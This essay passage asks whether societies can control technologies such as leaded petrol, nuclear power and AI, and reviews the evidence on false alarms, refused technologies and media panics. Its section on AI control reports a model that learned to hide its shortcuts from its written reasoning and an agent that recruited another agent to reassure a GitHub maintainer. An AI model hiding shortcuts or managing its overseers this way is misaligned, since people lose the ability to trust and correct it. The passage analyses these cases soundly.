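*Antiqua et nova*, which two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, applies this to AI and repeats that responsibility has to grow in proportion to power. It describes AI as a product of human intelligence, not another form of it, and concludes that only people can be morally responsible for what a machine does. This is close to Samuel's view, but the document, unlike Samuel, treats the danger as real and asks for serious attention to warnings that autonomous weapons could threaten humanity's survival.

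Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical, *Rerum novarum*, addressed the condition of workers in the industrial revolution, and the new pope saw AI as another such revolution. *Rerum novarum* urged employers to treat workers better, but it also defended institutional remedies, including workers' associations and fair wages.

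Better character would help prevent some harmful uses of AI, such as fraud or surveillance. It would help less with the problem that worries Christiano and Hinton, because a well-meaning engineer can still reward a model for the wrong thing, just as the father in "The Monkey's Paw" causes his son's death without meaning to.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known reply to these warnings is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argues that this will not require drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. The paper counts even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

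Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating an invention from its use. Researchers may improve a model in months, but companies then have to build products from it, and people have to change how they work before it makes much difference. With electric motors this took about forty years, because factories gained little until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous and rules slow adoption. In 1937, Ogburn had also found slow adoption reassuring.

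They also deny that intelligence by itself gives a machine power. A system can affect only what people connect it to, so they expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. They oppose attempts to restrict AI to a few trusted organisations because they think this would concentrate power and leave society fragile. They would rather make society better able to withstand accidents and attacks.

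Later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with several of the people behind a well-known forecast of rapid takeover. The two sides agreed that an AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade. They also agreed that nobody had solved the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Their dispute is therefore largely about what will happen and when, which fits what Koçak and colleagues found on the podcast.

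Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent. Some step between writing code and releasing a product limited the gain, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. These companies can use a new model the day they finish it, because they don't need to redesign a factory or get a regulator's approval. If the companies building the next model are the fastest to adopt AI, slow adoption in hospitals gives little protection.

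### The claim that AI is inevitable

The political scientists Fisher and Severini criticise the belief, often shared by optimists and pessimists, that transformative AI is bound to arrive. They trace it back at least to the historian Henry Adams, who in the 1900s noticed how quickly coal production was doubling and derived a general law of acceleration. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later extended such a law back to the Big Bang, and Altman has called the future that AI will bring "unstoppable".

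Fisher and Severini point out that the same data often fit several curves. Kurzweil sees exponential growth where his critic Theodore Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Modis is not much more reliable as a forecaster. In 2005 he expected internet use in the United States to settle at around 72 per cent of the population, but it is now about 92 per cent.

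They think believers and sceptics disagree on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether innovation will speed up or run into bottlenecks. In January 2025 they wrote that science could not settle any of these, which now looks too strong. One sceptical argument they cite, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, is that a system which learns from people will not do better than people, and this is now plainly false in mathematics.

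Their main point still holds, because a technology can be powerful without being inevitable. A company that thinks a rival will certainly build superintelligence has a strong reason to build it first, and if enough companies think so, they will make the prediction come true. Christiano takes AI seriously without being a determinist. He expects superintelligence soon, but according to Constantin he said that a pause would probably happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one.

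### Capability and control in December 2026

Sienicki and Sienicki proposed subtracting control from capability, but they concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure for AI. Evidence about the two can still be presented side by side.

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence of AI's capability. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points that had been open since 1946. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model also disproved a major conjecture about four-dimensional spheres, in papers dated 4 December. In a LessWrong post, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months; the previous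 record for a whole year was four.

Mathematics is also the field where control is easiest. A program called Lean can check a proof line by line, however quickly a machine produced it, and it checked the main result about spheres. Wiener's problem of time largely disappears when checking an answer is much faster than finding it.

Computer code is harder to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) tracked 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later had to undo did not rise. That is mildly good news for human control, although reviewers would not have undone a change if they had missed its fault.

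Nobody has anything like Lean for the behaviour of the models themselves. Developers watch for trouble partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 per cent less often, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone relying on the reasoning alone. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

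Tests for particular dangers have limits too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a laboratory trial in which 153 novices, some with help from AI models and some without, attempted tasks that a person making a virus would need to master. About 5 per cent of those with AI and 7 per cent of those without completed the core set, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is evidence that AI did not give beginners the skills of a virologist. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the group with AI did slightly better on four of the five separate tasks.

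The models in the trial also dated from mid-2025. By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as capable enough to need safeguards against helping with known biological or chemical weapons. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

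Three American states have passed laws that impose duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models. The dates and duties below come from The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the details of the Illinois audits come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| State | Law | In force | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
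| New York | RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

These laws were quick by the standards of earlier technologies. California's came into force less than three years after the pause letter, whereas the first American limit on lead in petrol took half a century. But the AI laws were still slow relative to progress in AI, which illustrates the pacing problem. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the difficulty of the tasks models can complete has been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, it would have grown about 27-fold between the pause letter and California's law taking effect.

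A veto also delayed regulation. In 2024, more than a year before the weaker law took effect, California's legislature passed a stronger bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models and would have allowed the state to sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it singled out models for their size rather than the risk in how people used them.

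The laws that passed mostly require disclosure. A company still writes its own safety framework, and a report due within 72 hours is of little use if the harm happens within an hour. The Illinois audits go further because they require someone outside the company to review it. Nobody can yet say whether the laws prevent harm, since only one has taken effect, less than a year ago.

### What is new about AI

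Some of the obstacles to controlling AI are familiar from earlier technologies. The companies that build AI pay for much of the research into its safety, as the makers of leaded petrol once did, and they compete with one another for customers and with foreign rivals for military advantage. O'Neill and colleagues think the economic system may be the real danger, because it rewards speed and profit over safety. They quote Hinton, who said the unemployment he expects is "not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system". But competition can be just as dangerous without capitalism, as it was when the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

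Unlike earlier technologies, AI can act on its own. When tests of leaded petrol misled the public, people at General Motors and the Bureau of Mines were responsible. But Claude's agent recruited a second agent to reassure the maintainer on GitHub, and in Google's training run the model learned to leave its shortcuts out of the record, though the developers had not meant to teach concealment. Safety tests are less reliable when training can change how a model behaves while it is being tested.

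AI may also speed up its own development. Better models write better code and run more experiments, which leads to better models. O'Neill and colleagues say that no earlier technology could accelerate its own progress without people. Earlier machines helped to build their successors, and steam engines pumped out the mines that supplied their coal, but engineers had to design each new machine.

The same ability could speed up work on controlling AI, since AI can search code for faults, monitor other AI systems and do safety research. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no current method has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution while improving themselves.

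This hope depends on how much AI speeds up research on control compared with research on dangerous systems. Suppose, as an invented example, that a dangerous system and the means of controlling it are each 24 months away at human speed. If AI makes research on the dangerous system three times as fast and research on control twice as fast, the system arrives after 8 months and the means of control after 12. With the speeds reversed, control comes first. If both kinds of research run three times as fast, both arrive after 8 months, but the faster research does not shorten the 12 months a legislature might take to pass a law.

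Safety research may well move more slowly than research on making models more capable, because its results are harder to check. A company can tell fairly quickly whether a new training method gives a more capable model, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI's proposed method for keeping its successors honest has worked, since a dishonest successor might pass the same tests.

For now, people still decide how fast AI develops. AI companies need enormous numbers of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and investors willing to pay for both, and a government could restrict any of these. Christiano's first request requires no new discovery, because companies already know how to make theft harder. He estimates that doing so would delay them by up to a year. They have not stopped to do it, and the power explanation accounts for that better than a lack of foresight does.

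## What studies of many technologies show

Leaded petrol, the atomic bomb and artificial intelligence come up in nearly every discussion of whether people can control technology, largely because they are alarming. The historian David Edgerton thinks similar selection has distorted the history of technology. In *The Shock of the Old* (2007), he complains that histories follow a few celebrated inventions and pass over most of the things people use.

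Edgerton also writes that the claim that technology is outpacing society was already "a commonplace" in the nineteenth century, and that the term "cultural lag" later made it academically respectable. The claim's age doesn't refute it, since a gap can widen for two hundred years. But many people who make the claim think society used to keep up and has only now fallen behind, and people living in that earlier period said the same about their own time.

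### Technology in use

Histories that focus on inventions make change look faster than it is. In March 2004, newspapers around the world reported that NASA's unmanned X-43A had flown for ten seconds at about seven times the speed of sound, and one presented the flight as the result of a century of steady progress. Edgerton points out that pilots had flown the X-15 at 6.7 times the speed of sound in the 1960s. The same B-52 bomber carried both aircraft into the air.

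The use of old technologies can also keep growing long after historians lose interest in them. Britain burned much more coal in the 1950s than in the 1850s, and the world burned more in 2000 than in 1950 or 1900. Edward Tenner, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books, picked out the example of India, where in 1981 draught animals still supplied more power than all machines combined.

This matters for the outpacing claim because harm comes from use. Londoners were complaining about coal smoke in the thirteenth century. In December 1952 a smog largely from coal fires killed at least 4,000 people in the city, and Parliament passed the Clean Air Act four years later. Lawmakers had had centuries to respond to coal. The pacing problem explains very little when the damage comes from an old technology in growing use.

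Edgerton adds that most inventions never come into use, so counting patents overstates both what people can do and how much they need to oversee. He also prefers the word "things" to "technology", because people speak of "our" technology as if everyone owned it, while a particular thing has a particular owner. A small number of people, firms and states control most things. Someone who says that humanity cannot control its technology may forget that a coal-fired power station has a manager who could switch it off. This fits the power explanation, although concentrated ownership doesn't prove that the owners know about a danger or gain from it.

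Judging a technology by how much it is used can also mislead, because it ignores what the technology could do. Edgerton is probably right that the horse contributed more to Nazi conquest than the V-2 rocket did. But by the same measure nuclear weapons have hardly mattered since August 1945, and people worry about them because of what they could do in a day. Tenner also objected that Edgerton never considers whether decades of small refinements might lead to a new burst of invention. The progress of AI since then suggests this was a fair question.

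### How memory inflates the rate of failure

Suppose that inventors introduce 1,000 technologies and that 200 of them are dangerous. In 160 of those cases somebody controls the danger before it does much harm, and in the other 40 control fails, so the true failure rate among the dangerous technologies is 20 per cent. Suppose also that people remember nine out of ten disasters but only one in twenty of the dangers controlled in time, because there is little to tell about those.

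| Outcome | Technologies | Share that people remember | Remembered cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous, control failed | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Dangerous, controlled in time | 160 | 5% | 8 |
| Harmless | 800 | 0% | 0 |

A historian who studied all 44 remembered cases would find that control had failed in 82 per cent of them, about four times the true rate. The apparent odds of failure are the true odds (40/160 = 0.25) multiplied by the ratio of the two chances of being remembered (0.90/0.05 = 18), which gives 4.5 to 1. Reading more history wouldn't help if the extra cases came from the same collective memory. The 40 disasters are still just as bad, and one of them could easily outweigh the 160 successes.

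Existing studies start from cases that somebody had already noticed, so the direction of their bias depends on what that person was looking for. Edgerton, for a different purpose, wants historians to study all the inventions of a given time, whatever became of them, and this approach could remedy the bias. To measure how often control fails, someone could take every product that went on sale in 1930 and record who warned about it, whether it did harm and who acted, but nobody seems to have done this.

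### Ignored warnings and alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second volume of a large project on hazards that governments were slow to deal with. It includes Needleman and Gee's history of leaded petrol. The first volume, published in 2001, covered 14 hazards to workers, public health and the environment. In every case, somebody had given a warning and nobody had acted on it in time. Readers can learn from such a collection how control fails, but they can't use it to estimate how often, because the editors chose only failures.

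The editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution and received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner then looked for examples and published the results in the second volume as *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which builds on Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action against the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist.

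| Verdict | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulation followed the alarm | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The most damaging of the four false alarms was over swine flu. After an outbreak at an American army base in early 1976, in which one soldier died, President Ford's experts voted unanimously for mass vaccination. About 40 million Americans were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. Vaccinated people were more likely to develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and doctors had reported 107 cases and six deaths by mid-December. In another of the false alarms, the US Department of Agriculture decided in 1971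 to have more maize planted because it expected another severe outbreak of a crop disease.

Only the other two false alarms, over saccharin and food irradiation, led a government to hold a technology back. With swine flu, the government had been too quick to use one. From 1977, saccharin carried a cancer warning in the United States because it caused bladder cancer in rats, though the mechanism appears not to matter in humans. American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation from the late 1960s until the early 1980s.

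Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings. Their figures can't support that comparison, because different people compiled the lists of ignored warnings and alleged false alarms for different reasons. Their count of four false alarms in 88 cases also leaves out false warnings that didn't lead to restrictions. It excludes the MMR vaccine for this reason, although the false warning led fewer British parents to have their children vaccinated. If all the unsettled and unregulated cases were false alarms, the total would be 47, or 53 per cent. The rate could therefore be anywhere from 5 to 53 per cent, even if all the study's other verdicts are right.

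Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the original study called many highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence of harm. For instance, it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. At least one entry in the published table supports this objection. It lists the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe.

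The compiled lists of false alarms included several real dangers, such as the destruction of the ozone layer, global warming, and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Anyone who used the lists as proof that alarms are usually wrong was counting these dangers as false alarms.

### Technologies that societies turned down

Critics of technological determinism ask whether people can refuse a technology. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) cites a 1998 book reporting that 53 per cent of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop.

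Fisher and Severini find the same belief in Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later ran Microsoft's AI division. Suleyman sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself and sometimes attributes it to demand, falling costs and the incentives of inventors and executives. The difference matters because if incentives drive the growth, changing them could slow it.

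In Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston calls the supposed inevitability of AI the latest version of determinism. According to the essay, people who argue that AI is inevitable consider sceptics as hopeless as the hand weavers who resisted mechanical looms in the early nineteenth century. The weavers, who lost, are also a remembered case. A successful refusal of a technology is easier to forget because it may leave nothing behind.

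AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* a search for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then investigated the promising ones. By October 2023 they had completed three investigations, which the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists with rough estimates of what the restraint cost.

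| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Challenge trials, which infect volunteers to test a vaccine | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the Covid-19 pandemic |

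A strict determinist would expect someone to have taken gains this large. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023) attributes the restraint mainly to social norms, especially where regulators enforced them. It adds that people blame regulators for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Scientists have the most influence early on. Geoengineering research was taboo for decades. A prominent scientist broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

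The main weakness, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is that it's unclear who could have collected the money. A Covid vaccine that arrived a month or two earlier might have been worth trillions of dollars to the world, but Pfizer could probably have kept very little of that. Giving up a technology shows less restraint if nobody can profit much from it. The method also favours successes, just as the first *Late lessons* volume favoured failures, so combining the two would not give an overall rate.

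Maas, who wrote Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), has compiled a longer list of about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, declined or abandoned, including some that many had thought inevitable. He says that many of these need much more analysis. A technology may be missing simply because it didn't work well enough, and it would be a mistake to call that restraint. For example, petrol cars displaced electric ones early in the twentieth century, when batteries were heavy and soon ran flat.

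The catalogues are good evidence that societies can refuse a technology, but much weaker evidence that they refuse the right ones. If the estimates in the table are roughly right, a great many people have died because of caution about nuclear power and challenge trials. AI Impacts also warns that stopping most AI systems would not be enough if a single one could endanger everyone. The danger from nuclear power, by contrast, grows with the number of plants, so a country that prevents most of them from opening avoids most of the danger.

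### Panics over new media

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on a study of several hundred children. She had concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime and horror on the radio and in films, and that many consumed it much as an alcoholic drinks. Others later made similar complaints about comic books, television, video games and social media. Orben, a psychologist, thinks these episodes follow a cycle:

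1. A new technology spreads quickly and people worry about its effect on children.
2. Politicians win attention by taking up the worry, and leave scientists to find the answers.
3. The scientists have no theory to carry over from the previous technology, so they start again with the same basic questions.
4. Before they have useful answers, a newer technology arrives and everyone turns to that instead.

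Orben's narrative of the cycle is persuasive, and the quotations she has collected from different decades are strikingly alike. But she didn't draw a sample of technologies, so we can't tell from her article how many new media cause a panic or how many panics turn out to be groundless. Her examples are all media that people worried about, and she doesn't compare them with any that spread without causing alarm.

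Orben doesn't argue that the fears were all false, though histories like hers are often used to dismiss parents' current worries. In her account, a panic usually ends because attention moves on, and research rarely settles the matter. Parents stopped worrying about radio after television arrived, and they would have done so whether or not radio had harmed anyone. She also accepts the Collingridge dilemma, so she suggests that expert panels recommend provisional policies early and that other researchers keep checking whether those policies work. Her complaint that research is too slow to guide policy is a version of the institutional gap.

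### The argument from past false alarms

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, make a careful version of the argument that past alarms about technology were wrong, so the one about AI probably is too. They are replying to a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues in which AI answers questions so well that people stop working things out for themselves and shared knowledge decays. One of their objections is that people had the same fear about writing, printing, the telephone and the internet. They accept that this doesn't prove the new fear false, but think a long run of failed predictions should lower anyone's initial estimate that it is true.

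That is sensible in principle, but it depends on an unbiased list. People enjoy repeating foolish predictions, so famous false alarms are as unrepresentative as famous disasters. It can also be hard to say whether an alarm was false. In the *Phaedrus*, Thamus predicted that people would rely on written marks instead of their own memories. Kallel and El Louadi describe nearly the same change when they say that writing extended memory by moving it outside the head, but they disagree with him about whether it was bad.

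The past alarms on the list also have to resemble the new one. Someone in 1925 who reasoned from earlier fears about novels and telephones would have concluded that leaded petrol was safe. Kallel and El Louadi themselves point out that earlier tools stored or transmitted people's reasoning, whereas AI can do the reasoning itself. If that difference matters, the history of writing and printing is a poor guide to AI.

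An alarm can be worth attention even if most alarms are false. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 technologies are dangerous, and that people raise the alarm about 180 of these and 240 of the 800 harmless ones. Then 240 of the 420 alarms, or 57 per cent, are false. But a technology that people have raised the alarm about has a 43 per cent chance of being dangerous (180/420), compared with 3 per cent for one that they haven't (20/580).

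The argument from past false alarms is weakest when the harm is rare and nobody can undo it. If 30 alarms about the end of civilisation had each independently had a 5 per cent chance of being right, there would be a 21 per cent chance that all 30 were wrong (0.95 to the thirtieth power). Thirty false alarms therefore wouldn't rule out a 5 per cent chance that the next one is right. That risk might be tolerable for a faulty toaster, because the owner can replace it and the manufacturer can learn from the mistake, but it is far too high for the end of civilisation. As with nuclear war, nobody would be left to record a correct alarm about human extinction.

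Costs matter as well as probabilities. If a $1 precaution reliably prevents a $1,000 loss, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 1 in 1,000, even if nearly all such alarms are false. As with Jonas's rule, a determined pessimist could justify almost anything this way, and the precaution may fail or be dangerous itself, as the swine flu vaccine was for some people. So anyone raising an alarm still has to explain how the harm would happen and why the precaution would prevent it.

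Some alarms look false only because people acted on them. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat, can react in the body to form chemicals that cause cancer. Hansen and Tickner describe how the US Department of Agriculture decided against a ban and in 1978 ordered producers to use less nitrite and add a compound that blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of a monitoring programme, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of these chemicals. Two decades later, critics listed nitrites among the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times. A similar list in 1994 included ozone depletion, seven years after countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals that cause it.

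People who give warnings can't take credit every time nothing happens, though, or no warning could ever be wrong. We can judge the warning about nitrites using measurements from before and after the rule, and the one about the ozone layer using well-tested chemistry. The "millennium bug" is harder to judge. Before 1 January 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong. Countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries also ran software that American companies had already repaired, so they avoided failures partly because of other people's precautions.
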